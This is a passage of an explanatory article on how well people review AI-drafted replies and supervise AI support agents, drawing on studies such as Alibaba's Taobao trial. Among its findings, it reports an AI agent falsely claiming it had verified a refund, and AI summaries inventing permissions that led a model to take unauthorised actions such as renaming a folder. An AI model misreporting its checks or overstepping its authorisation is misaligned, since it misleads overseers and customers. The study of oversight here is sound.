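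Participants in the study often sent wrong drafts when they had given the model no input. With a tool that generated a whole reply at once, they sent 77.8% of the drafts without further editing. Most had first typed some instructions for the model, and those replies were usually fine. But across the study's two AI tools, participants let the model write 83 replies with no input, and 49% of those left out a key fact from the briefing, compared with 13% of replies written by hand. The senders had the missing fact and could reopen the briefing at any time.

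Participants chose whether to give instructions, so the 83 replies may have come from the least careful people. Participants also had little at stake. But many agent-assist tools also show a draft before the worker has typed anything. If the customer has told the worker on the phone that the laptop box is open, and the model doesn't have that information, the worker has to notice that the draft doesn't account for it.

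Reviewers may also pay less attention when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that their results may reflect what psychologists call a "vigilance decrement", a decline in attention during long monitoring, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious error. Medical Economics quotes their reasoning that complacency grows as a system becomes more reliable. If so, a better tool would make fewer errors, but reviewers would catch a smaller share of them. Whether fewer errors reached customers would depend on the size of both changes.

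None of the experiments described here tested that claim by varying how often the drafts were wrong, and all of them used far more errors than a company would tolerate. About one draft in five was wrong for Biro's physicians, and one suggestion in three or four was wrong for Dratsch's radiologists. It is also reasonable for workers to check less carefully when errors are rare, even though a wrong draft looks just like a correct one. If 199 drafts out of 200 are correct, reading each one as though it were probably false would waste most of a worker's day.

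A small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews shows how an AI's failure to flag a problem can mislead people. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers detected a median of 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, and reading images is different from reading text. Still, the result makes the ketoacidosis misses easier to understand, because a physician who sees no warning in a draft may assume that the message doesn't need one.

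### Anchoring on a finished text

Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure or answer to pull later judgements towards it. Eye doctors in Sharma and colleagues' study described it frankly. One normally tells patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair. The AI draft said one week, and he left it because it was "not completely wrong". Another said that the AI's answers "can manipulate our thinking".

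When the first doctor writes from scratch, he asks himself what the patient should do, but when he has a draft in front of him, he asks whether it is wrong enough to be worth changing. A draft can pass this easier test while giving advice he would never have given himself. Doctors can still catch serious mistakes. When asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye, the AI answered no, and a doctor corrected the answer to yes.

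The evidence from reply drafts is most direct for this cause, although it comes mainly from what nine doctors said in group discussions. Their editing logs are consistent with what they said, since they left about three-quarters of the drafts unchanged, but many of those drafts were good as written. Zindulka and colleagues found a related effect in finished emails. Different people's replies to the same message had an average similarity of 0.76 on a computer measure when AI had drafted them, compared with 0.58 when people wrote them by hand. People who keep most of a draft will produce similar texts, so the measure can't show whether the drafts also changed what they thought.

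Fluent prose might make reviewers more likely to accept a draft, because a well-written reply looks as if somebody has thought about it. Sánchez calls this concern plausible but notes that none of the studies in the review tested it directly. A proper test would give reviewers the same false claim in polished and clumsy versions and compare how often they catch it. Without one, we don't know how much the smooth wording around the 30-day error makes it harder to notice.

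The length of drafts may also matter, because each correct sentence around a mistake adds to what a reviewer has to read to find it. One of the eye doctors complained of "a maze of information" and said it wasn't trivial to read eight lines and decide what to add and delete. Seegmiller and colleagues raise the same worry about long drafts from unadapted models.

### Time pressure and pay

Correcting a draft takes longer than approving it. In the experiment with the eye doctors, they took 52 seconds on average to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds when they had a draft. Editing a draft took about 50 seconds, which implies that they spent roughly 21 seconds on each draft they sent unchanged, so nearly all of the time saved came from the unchanged drafts.

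When an employer pays support workers by the chat, as Taobao has done, a worker who spends half a minute checking a draft earns less. If she catches an error, the customer and the company benefit. She therefore has a financial reason to approve whatever looks acceptable, even if she is conscientious and doesn't particularly trust the software.

That argument is an inference from the incentives. None of the experiments here varied the reviewers' pay or gave them less time, and the evidence from Taobao on busy workers is mixed. Medical Economics lists burnout and workload among the possible reasons for the physicians' misses, but it doesn't measure their effect either. Time pressure could even reduce the number of wrong drafts sent, because a hurried clinician may ignore a long draft and type two lines of her own. That would help explain the low use of drafts in hospitals.

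### Knowing enough to object

A careful and unhurried reviewer will still miss an error if she lacks the knowledge to recognise it. Clinicians checking notes produced by speech recognition usually have that knowledge, because they were in the room and heard what was said. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also finds that omissions are harder to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

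Someone reviewing a reply to a new question has no such memory to compare it with, so she has to work out the answer herself, which is the effort the draft was supposed to save. This may be why access to a strong model doesn't always help. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why, but the physicians may have dismissed some of the model's good advice because they couldn't tell when it was right. A reviewer who judges drafts poorly can reject correct text as well as accept false text.

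Reviewers could also lose knowledge they once had. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced specialists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the specialists found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

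Sánchez points out that the patients in the two periods may have differed, or something else at the centres may have changed. The study also can't show whether any loss of skill lasts. It was the only direct evidence of such a loss that the review found, and it concerns a visual skill that people use many times a day. It is unknown whether support workers forget a returns policy in the same way.

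New workers may never learn the policy if they have drafts on the screen from the start. The outages at the American software company suggest that workers do learn something from the drafts they follow, but the only evidence is their speed, and a worker who learned an outdated returns policy from a draft would also answer quickly.

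## What changes when the AI writes to the customer and a person supervises?

A worker who supervises an AI agent usually can't stop a wrong answer before the customer reads it, so her main decision is when to take over. The best evidence comes from Alibaba's trial of supervised AI on Taobao in August 2024, a few months after its trial of AI drafts. Customers with standard requests got faster service but rated it lower, and workers who took over from the AI agent improved some conversations much more than others.

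### How the trial worked

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 support workers to supervise the AI agent, while another 345 handled every chat themselves. The trial ran from 15 to 31 August. Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before it began.

When Taobao's first-line chatbot couldn't solve a standard request and the chat went to a supervisor, the AI agent wrote the replies. It identified the problem from the order and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions and proposed a solution from the same decision trees human workers follow. Payment problems accounted for 73% of the chats it finished without help.

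Supervisors also wrote to customers of their own. Workers in the study averaged about three open chats at once, counting both those they were writing and those they were only watching. The two monitoring algorithms therefore did much of the watching. Once a worker took over a chat, she had to finish it herself.

Alibaba paid workers for each chat. For requests that only a person could handle, it multiplied this pay by a bonus based on service quality. For standard requests, it paid the worker whether she or the AI agent finished the chat, and Wang and colleagues mention no quality bonus. If there was none, a supervisor earned the same for a standard chat whether she ignored it or stepped in to fix a problem.

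### Faster chats and lower ratings

Access to the AI agent cut the average duration of all chats by about 3%. Ratings didn't clearly change, and neither did the share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days. But standard requests made up only about 6% of the chats, so even a large effect on them would barely change the overall average.

For standard requests, chats became about 15% shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 points on the five-point scale. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points. That increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis, which used daily averages for each worker, but a similar increase was significant with hourly averages. It is too early to conclude that the AI agent solved as many problems as people did.

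Customers whose requests needed a person benefited slightly. Supervisors finished these chats about 2% faster than they otherwise would have, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. They also switched to other chats less often and spent six seconds less away from each customer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI agent took over some of the workload, so supervisors could give more attention to the customers they were serving themselves. If so, at least some of the time the AI saved went to those customers rather than to watching the AI.

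Alibaba chose the supervisors at random, so these differences are good evidence of what the new arrangement caused. But they reflect the combined effect of the AI agent, the algorithms and the takeovers, so they can't show which part lowered the ratings.

### Four ways a supervised chat could go

Wang and colleagues sorted the supervised chats by whether a person took over and why. They matched 11,069 of these chats with chats that workers in the other group had handled from the start. The chats in each pair involved the same kind of problem, similar customers and workers, and first messages of similar mood and urgency.

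| What happened | Share of the 11,069 chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within seven days | Customer rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: an algorithm detected a request beyond the AI agent's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation: an algorithm detected frustration or doubt about the service | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 percentage points higher | 0.93 lower |
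| Takeover by the worker on her own judgement | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3.2 percentage points lower, on weak evidence | 0.52 lower |
| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

The researchers estimated changes in the logarithm of duration, which the table converts to percentages. For emotional escalations, their estimate of 0.408 means that chats took about 1.5 times as long (e^0.408 ≈ 1.50).

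The AI agent finished only about a third of the chats alone, even though Alibaba had limited it to standard requests. Workers took over the rest, but they started only about one in five of those takeovers themselves. When a request was too hard for the AI agent, a worker could restore the usual standard of service by spending more time on it, but extra time didn't do this when the customer was already frustrated.

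These matched comparisons support weaker causal claims than the randomised ones. Matching makes the chats similar at the start, but the four groups depend on what happened afterwards. Every emotional escalation involves a customer who showed frustration or doubt, while many customers in the matching chats probably stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would also have lost patience with a human agent, so the AI agent and the takeover probably caused less than the full 0.93-point difference.

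The same problem affects the takeovers that workers chose to make. These would look more effective than they were if workers stepped in where they thought they could help, and less effective if workers picked the hardest cases.

Ratings were 0.86 points lower in chats with no escalation, which this kind of selection can't easily explain. Neither the algorithms nor the supervisors had acted on any sign of trouble in these chats, so one would expect the customers to be happier than average. Wang and colleagues think that customers disliked the AI agent's style of communication, since repeat contacts did not rise. That is plausible, though a customer who believes a wrong answer may not come back within a week either. Only about one in six customers in this comparison left a rating. Even so, a company can't assume that a customer was satisfied just because the chat wasn't escalated.

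### Why late takeovers went badly

Emotional escalations tended to come much later in the conversation than technical escalations or workers' own takeovers. An algorithm that looks for frustration can react only after the customer has shown some. The AI agent handled an average of 57% of the exchanges in chats with an emotional escalation, compared with 35% in chats with a technical escalation and 40% in those where workers stepped in on their own.

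Workers also seem to have tried less hard after these late takeovers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. Wang and colleagues used a language model to score what the workers wrote and checked a sample of its scores against human judgements. The model classed workers as proactive, for example by explaining or following up unasked, in 44% of emotional escalations and 57% of the others. Workers also sought less information and offered less specific solutions, but showed about as much empathy.

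Wang and colleagues connect this with learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying after learning that one's actions make no difference. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Lu likewise says that workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to reverse a bad experience.

The evidence for that motive is indirect, because the researchers did not report asking the workers about it. One message fewer could also mean that an angry customer left sooner, or that the AI agent had already collected the order number. Another possible explanation is the pay scheme. If Alibaba rewarded only the number of standard chats, workers gained nothing by spending extra time on a customer who was going to leave a one-star rating anyway.

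The researchers conclude that the main advantage of workers' own takeovers was their early timing. Workers put in similar effort after these takeovers and after technical escalations, which also came early. But the researchers didn't randomize the timing, so the trial doesn't prove that making the same takeover earlier would have saved the conversation. A supervisor also needs spare attention to step in early. The workers who did so had slightly fewer chats open on average, 2.65 compared with 2.96 in emotional escalations.

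A company could have some workers only supervise AI agents. They might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the software had already annoyed, and they could lose touch with ordinary problems. Lu says such workers should get extra training, incentives and recognition. Alibaba's mixed role avoids some of that strain and helped its other customers, though it may delay takeovers. The trial didn't compare the two designs.

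### Responsible for a conversation she didn't write

Alibaba made the worker assigned to each supervised chat responsible for completing it. Workers wrote nothing in a third of these chats, and in a typical emotional escalation they joined after more than half of the conversation had taken place. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, argue that accountability requires enough understanding for the job, access to the evidence, authority to decide and an opportunity to respond. Alibaba's supervisors had the authority and could open the chat, but whether they had a real opportunity to respond depended on what else they were doing at the time. This is one reason it would be unfair to blame them for everything the AI agent wrote.

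A supervisor's accountability depends partly on when she could first have noticed the error. She can be asked to explain her choice if she watched the AI agent give a wrong answer and let it continue, but she made no such choice if she was typing to another customer and no alert had appeared. A transcript doesn't show which of these happened, so the company would also need to record when alerts appeared and which chat the supervisor had open.

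A worker who takes over a chat also has to deal with the AI agent's promises. Suppose the electronics shop lets an AI agent answer customers directly, and the agent tells the laptop's owner that he has 30 days to return it. He asks who pays for the postage, and the agent passes the chat to a worker. She never agreed to the 30 days, but the customer has been dealing with one shop in one conversation. If she answers only the question about postage, she in effect confirms the promise. She can't correct it or seek permission to honour it unless she knows that the agent made it.

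### What has to pass across at a takeover

The worker needs to know what the AI agent promised, what it checked and what it did. In the laptop case, it promised a return within 30 days. It may have checked the purchase date but not the rule for opened electronics. It may have sent a return label but not opened a refund. A "return approved" note could describe any of these situations, and the worker might reasonably assume that someone had checked the policy.

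In the Taobao chat about the missing refund, the AI agent told the customer that it had verified the refund. A summary that read "refund verified" would have matched the chat but misled the worker, because the agent had only claimed to check.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the minimum information for handing over an AI agent's work: the original request word for word, what the agent achieved, what it tried without success, the current state and the reason for the escalation. The agent can also include next steps if it labels them as suggestions. The list is sensible for a technical task, but it has no separate item for promises to a customer, so a support team would have to add one.

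Some designs also require the receiver to act. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared by people and AI agents, the person who receives work at the end of a shift must accept it, and the handover becomes part of the permanent record. The record shows who took responsibility and when, but not whether that person understood what they accepted.

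Zhu and colleagues looked at how three commercial products pass a conversation to a person. Microsoft Copilot Studio sends the chat history and relevant data, Intercom Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. Zhu and colleagues found no test of the receiver's understanding in any of the three. They recommend asking receivers to explain the work and name the questions that remain open, but note that a correct answer doesn't prove full understanding.

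A support worker can't take a test while a customer waits, but she could start by telling him what she thinks has happened: "You were told that you could return the laptop within 30 days, and I'm checking that now." The customer can correct her if she has misread the chat, and he learns that the promise is in doubt before he sends the laptop back.

An AI agent can also ask for help without giving up the chat. CHAP describes a customer with two orders who asks to cancel without saying whether he means both. The AI agent privately sends the worker a question with a few possible answers, and follows a preset default if she doesn't reply in time. This could stop an error before it reaches the customer. But a busy worker will sometimes miss the question, so the default should be harmless, such as leaving both orders alone until the customer clarifies.

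### When the summary is wrong

A worker who takes over a conversation can read all of it or rely on a summary. The summary is quicker, and a good AI summary may be better than a colleague's. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that writes notes during a conversation and lets the support worker correct them. Human reviewers gave the AI's notes 0.87 out of 1 for completeness, compared with 0.62 for workers' own notes, and in English they also rated the AI's notes as more accurate. Handling time fell by up to 9% for complex cases that involved three or more workers.

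Those notes summarised what human workers had said, but how the system treats promises is relevant to AI agents too. Airbnb's automated quality check defines a commitment as something the worker promises to do after the conversation, such as calling back. "You have 30 days to return it" would not count, because it promises the customer a right and leaves the worker nothing to do. Grammar can also make it unclear whether the worker has promised anything. The researchers had trouble with Spanish notes partly because workers used both *enviaré*, "I will send", and *enviaría*, "I would send".

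People were also poor at spotting faulty records of promises. Airbnb's reviewers checked 522 summaries, and their judgements on commitments matched an expert auditor's 96.5% of the time. But their recall was only 0.33, which seems to mean that they found about one in three of the rare summaries that failed to record a promise properly. A checker built on GPT-4o had a recall of 0.58. Reviewers can have a high rate of agreement with the auditor and still miss most of the errors that matter, because nearly all of the summaries were fine.

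AI compared less favourably with people in a hospital study. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), three physicians assessed notes for 50 patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. They found errors in 9.6% of the AI's notes and 2.0% of those written by physicians. The AI rarely invented facts, and its mistakes more often involved faulty logic. It was built on a small 2023 model, so current systems should do better. The physicians at that hospital also had to follow a set template, which may be why their notes compared better with the AI's than those of Airbnb's workers did.

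Omissions remain a problem in newer work. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested a tool that searches AI-written summaries of hospital stays for missing information. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions in each of 25 summaries, and in 24 of them both confirmed at least one that mattered. Of the 250 possible omissions, at least one clinician considered 141 important, but both did so for only 71. Since even two clinicians often disagreed about what a summary needed, a worker can't safely assume that it contains everything she would have wanted to know.

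A summary can also add false information. When a conversation grows too long for an AI agent to process, the agent may write a summary and continue from that alone. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested this with small open models on invented office tasks, using a record of which actions each task allowed. On new tasks, between 0.1% and 1.3% of summaries, depending on the model, included a permission that didn't exist, and between 1.2% and 2.4% included a made-up restriction. The true rates may be higher because AI reviewers read only the summaries that an automatic filter had flagged.

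In one case, a man approved renaming a folder and later withdrew his approval. The summary mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal, and the AI that continued from it renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text, the AI never renamed the folder. Across the main tests on new tasks, replacing such sentences cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. The drop was smaller in a later test, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

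A person who takes over a chat might be more sceptical than a small model, and she can ask the customer or a colleague. But a summary that says "manager approved refund" gives her little reason to ask. An invented restriction is less dramatic, but it can leave a customer waiting for an approval that nobody needs. Chu changed one line in the AI's instructions from a vague warning that some actions need approval to a statement that only the rules or the user's request could require it. This cut the share of summaries on new tasks that contained an invented restriction from 1.8% to 0.3%.

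The original conversation was a better safeguard than the summary. An AI that received the full history took unauthorised action in none of the 120 main runs and in 4 of the 48 later ones. A support worker rarely has time to reread everything, but a summary could link each promise to the message in which the AI agent made it. The worker could then open the message about the 30 days and check it against the policy before telling the laptop's owner anything about postage.

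## How can an organisation tell whether review works, and what improves it?

Reviewing AI drafts protects customers only if reviewers catch enough of the wrong ones. A company can estimate how many they catch, but not from the easiest figures to collect, such as how often workers edit a draft. Several changes to the screen or the job might help reviewers catch more errors, though much of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

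### How many wrong messages get through

Let N be the number of drafts, e the share of them that are wrong and c the catch rate. If workers use every draft they don't catch, the number of wrong messages that reach customers is

N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose a company's model writes 10,000 drafts a month, 5% of them are wrong, and workers catch 80% of the wrong ones. Customers then receive 100 of the 500 wrong drafts. The company switches to a better model that gets only 2% wrong, but workers come to trust it and their catch rate falls to 30%. Customers now receive 140 of the 200 wrong drafts, 40 more than before. Workers would have to catch half of the new model's wrong drafts to bring the number back down to 100.

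It is uncertain whether catch rates fall like this. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people searching images detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also decided faster that no target was there. These findings may not apply to support workers, who read sentences, where errors have no distinctive appearance.

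An experiment with written advice found no such decline. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers at charities in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps, a US benefit with complicated rules. They gave the caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions about the benefit; 31 answered alone and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100% by choosing in advance which suggestions would be right.

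Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and the rate did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Their guesses about the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). If people can't tell a good chatbot from a bad one, they have little reason to check its suggestions less carefully when it improves. But these caseworkers saw only 45 suggestions, and a support worker who sees thousands may learn that the drafts are usually fine.

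The formula also leaves out the harm that reviewers can do to correct drafts. On the hardest questions, caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion chose the right answer only 68% of the time, though that was far better than the 22% they managed alone. If s is the share of correct drafts that reviewers turn into wrong messages, the full count is

N × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s]

With the better model, an s of 1% would add 98 wrong messages a month, almost as many as the old model's total. A quiz answer is easier to get wrong than an edit to a finished reply, so s is probably much lower in customer support than it was for these caseworkers. A company should still measure s alongside the catch rate, because a worker who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

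### What the usual measures show

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unedited sends | How often workers use drafts exactly as written | Whether those drafts were right |
| Edit distance | How much of the text workers change | Whether the changes mattered |
| Time from display to sending | Which drafts workers sent too quickly to have read | What a worker did during a longer wait |
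| Ratings and later complaints | Errors that customers notice and report | Errors that customers believe |
| Audits of sent messages | What share of messages are wrong | How many wrong drafts the workers stopped |
| Planted errors | The catch rate for the kinds of error planted | How often real drafts are wrong |

Edit distance is the fewest characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Correcting "30 days" to "14 days" in the electronics shop's draft takes two replacements. Changing "Hi" to "Good afternoon" takes more than ten edits, so a worker who rewrites the greeting but leaves the wrong deadline appears to have reviewed the draft more thoroughly than one who corrects only the deadline.

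Timing can identify the worst cases. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 120-word draft takes half a minute to read, so a worker who sends it after four seconds hasn't read it all. A two-minute gap is harder to interpret because she may have spent it in another customer's chat.

Customer ratings are a poor substitute for checking the answers, since on Taobao ratings rose but repeat contacts did not fall. Ni and colleagues therefore advise companies to track speed, customers' perceptions and problem resolution together. Even these three measures would miss cases where a customer believes a false answer.

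In an audit, someone who knows the policy checks a random sample of sent messages against the rules and the customer's record. This estimates the share of sent messages that are wrong, e × (1 − c), where e is the share of drafts with errors and c is the share of those that workers catch. The audit alone can't separate the model's performance from the workers'. If 1% of sent messages are wrong, the model might be making errors in 5% of drafts and the workers catching 80% of them, or it might be making errors in 2% and the workers catching half.

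To separate the two, the auditor also has to check the original drafts, including those that workers discarded, and see what happened to the wrong ones. The company therefore needs a log that keeps both the draft and the message the worker sent. The audit sample also has to be large. If 2% of drafts are wrong, an auditor has to check about 2,500 to find 50 errors. Auditors also miss errors. Airbnb's reviewers overlooked most of the faulty records of promises.

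### Planting errors on purpose

A company can find out sooner whether review works by writing some wrong drafts itself and counting how many its workers catch. Airports have used a similar method, called threat image projection, for years. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of real luggage, then tells the screener afterwards that the threat was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to the job.

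Suppose the electronics shop plants 50 wrong drafts among a month's real ones and its workers catch 20. The catch rate is 40%, but with so few drafts, luck plays a large part. A standard way to allow for this is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.4), n is the number of planted drafts (50) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 28% to 54%. If 2% of the shop's 10,000 real drafts are wrong, customers could be getting from 92 to 144 wrong messages a month. That range includes 100, the number of wrong messages at the company with the old model, so the shop couldn't tell whether it was doing better or worse than that company.

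Narrowing the margin to about five points either way would take roughly 370 planted drafts. Individual scores are much less reliable. A worker who catches two out of five also has a catch rate of 40%, but her interval runs from 12% to 77%, so a manager would learn almost nothing about her. The formula also assumes that each catch is independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger if a few workers handled most of the planted drafts.

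The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and his co-authors asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed a weapon passing through another object or lying at an odd angle, and others showed a gun where no terrorist would leave it, such as on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when the threat was inside a bag. Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so the scores probably overstate how well screeners would detect real ones. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on these tests also do better on a separate certification test.

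A draft planted to test reviewers would be too easy to spot if its grammar were clumsy. The best source of planted errors is probably the company's own record of mistakes. For example, it could insert an old deadline into an otherwise correct reply. The company would also need drafts that leave out a condition, since reviewers seem to find omissions harder to notice, and drafts that describe another customer's order.

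Planting errors may also improve review directly. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for the letter T among Ls on screens where it rarely appeared. When the researchers added 50 screens with known answers and showed the students where each T had been, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, with no increase in false alarms.

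When students had to look for both T and O, their improvement on each letter was proportional to how often it had appeared in the added screens. If the same holds for text, a company that plants only wrong deadlines would make its workers better at noticing wrong deadlines but might do little to help them notice missing warnings. Feedback also helped in another experiment, where students who received it found 75.1% of targets, compared with 68.0% for those who didn't.

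Becker and colleagues also cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the image tests, compared with airports that hadn't. This makes the measured catch rate slightly harder to interpret, because it describes workers who know they are being tested. The rate may not last if a company runs one test and then stops.

### Keeping planted errors away from customers

A planted draft that reaches a customer is worse than an ordinary mistake, because the company wrote the false statement deliberately. The drafting software should therefore mark each planted draft before the worker sees it and block its delivery. If she clicks "send", the software holds the message, shows her the error and replaces the draft with the genuine one, which delays the reply by a few seconds. The software also has to hold anything else she writes in that conversation until it has shown her the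 error, since she might paste the false sentence into her own reply.

The company could avoid the risk entirely by replaying old conversations in a separate queue with no live customers. Workers may check more carefully there if they realise it is a test, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation may have done. I expect most hospitals would accept that drawback for messages about urgent symptoms, since even a short delay or a faulty block could hurt a patient.

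Replays are also the only sensible way to test someone who supervises an AI agent. The agent's messages go straight to the customer, so planting an error in a live chat would mean lying to the customer.

The tests also deceive workers. A company can reduce that problem by telling them beforehand that some drafts will contain planted errors, without saying which, and by explaining each error straight afterwards. It should also tell them what it will do with the results. A few planted drafts reveal little about one worker, so using them to cut her pay would be unfair even if the tests were well designed.

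### Showing the source beside the draft

A worker can check the 30-day claim much faster if the relevant passage of the returns policy is already on her screen. Showing the passage is probably the easiest remedy to justify, but there is little direct evidence for it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews research in which explanations of AI advice sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

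By that standard, quoting the sentence that contains the 14-day rule should help, while linking to a twelve-page policy may not. A paragraph the model generates to explain its reasoning could even do harm if it adds persuasive text but no independent evidence.

Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot* describes a tool that caseworkers use while on the phone with clients. It includes direct quotations from its sources with each answer. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers, about 65% of those with access used the tool, and use declined over time. These figures don't measure whether the quotations helped caseworkers catch errors. Gosciak and her co-authors, who tested suggestions without citations, recommend verbatim quotations and are studying their effect on accuracy. They note that earlier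 work found citations increased people's trust, which could be harmful when an answer is wrong.

A quotation can also come from the wrong document. If the search retrieved the shop's old returns page, the passage beside the draft would read 30 days and appear to confirm it. In the trade-press guide *Agent Assist Safety*, Carter (2026) recommends also showing the policy's name and the date it was last updated. This advice is untested, but a date from three years ago would at least give the worker a reason to look further.

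The screen could also list the draft's assumptions. *AI Watchdog* describes research on data analysis in which people checked an AI's work better when the AI divided the task into steps and assumptions they could edit. For the laptop, a line reading "Assumes the box is unopened" would show the worker which fact to check.

Drafts also have to be easy to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A support worker who has to dismiss a draft, reopen the policy and type a new reply is discouraged in the same way.

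### Asking for the worker's answer first

Another approach is to make the worker commit to an answer before she sees the draft. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt the habit of accepting suggestions. According to *AI Watchdog*, in tasks with a single decision, these measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations.

The results vary a good deal, though. In a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three different forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The measures helped least with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, whom a company might most want to slow down. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse.

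A simple delay may not be enough either. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to wait before answering and still missed rare targets. A worker who can't click "send" for five seconds may spend the time reading another chat.

Asking the worker to write a whole reply first would defeat the purpose of AI drafting, but the software could ask her for one fact before showing the draft, such as the return period for the laptop. If she has typed "14 days", she is more likely to notice that the draft gives 30, and the software can compare the two numbers for her. If she doesn't know the answer, she learns that she needs to look it up. None of the studies described here tested this on replies to customers, so a company that tries it should plant errors in drafts before and after the change to see whether workers catch more of them.

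### Holding back drafts on some questions

A company can also withhold drafts where a mistake would do serious harm. Carter recommends that the software require a person's approval, which he calls a hard stop, for anything that changes money, identity or policy. Gosciak and her co-authors go further and suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as whether someone is eligible for benefits.

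Their results complicate that idea, because caseworkers who got no help were often wrong. The comparison below uses the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw an incorrect suggestion.

| Difficulty | Correct answers without a suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

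Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered alone. Correct suggestions did the most good on hard ones. From these figures one can work out how accurate suggestions have to be before they help on average. If a is their accuracy, they raise the share of correct answers on easy questions when

85.4a + 29.7(1 − a) > 75

This gives an a of about 81% for easy questions, but only 17% for hard ones, because caseworkers had so little to lose on those. The threshold for easy questions is based on only four questions, so it is a rough guide.

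High stakes are therefore a poor reason to withhold a draft from a worker who doesn't know the answer. On a difficult refund dispute, she might do worse alone than with a draft that is usually right. Withholding it makes sense if the company also sends the question to someone who knows the policy. For routine questions that experienced workers answer correctly from memory, a company might do better without drafts unless they are very accurate.

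### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers should catch more errors than one, but usually fewer than they would if their misses were independent. If each catches 40% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so together they catch 64%. Suppose instead that half the errors are obvious enough for each reviewer to catch 80% of them, while the other half depend on a rule that neither knows. Each reviewer still catches 40% overall, but together they catch only 48%. To add much more than that, the second reviewer has to know something the first doesn't, such as the missing rule.

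Becker and colleagues cite one visual search study in which having two people search reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it didn't. They add that the practice can be prohibitively expensive.

With the British assistant Caddy, someone more experienced does the second check. Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, developed Caddy with a government AI team to help advisers answer questions on topics such as debt and welfare benefits. According to Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, an adviser types a client's question into the office chat program. Caddy then searches trusted sources, which at first were only the government and Citizens Advice websites, and drafts an answer with links.

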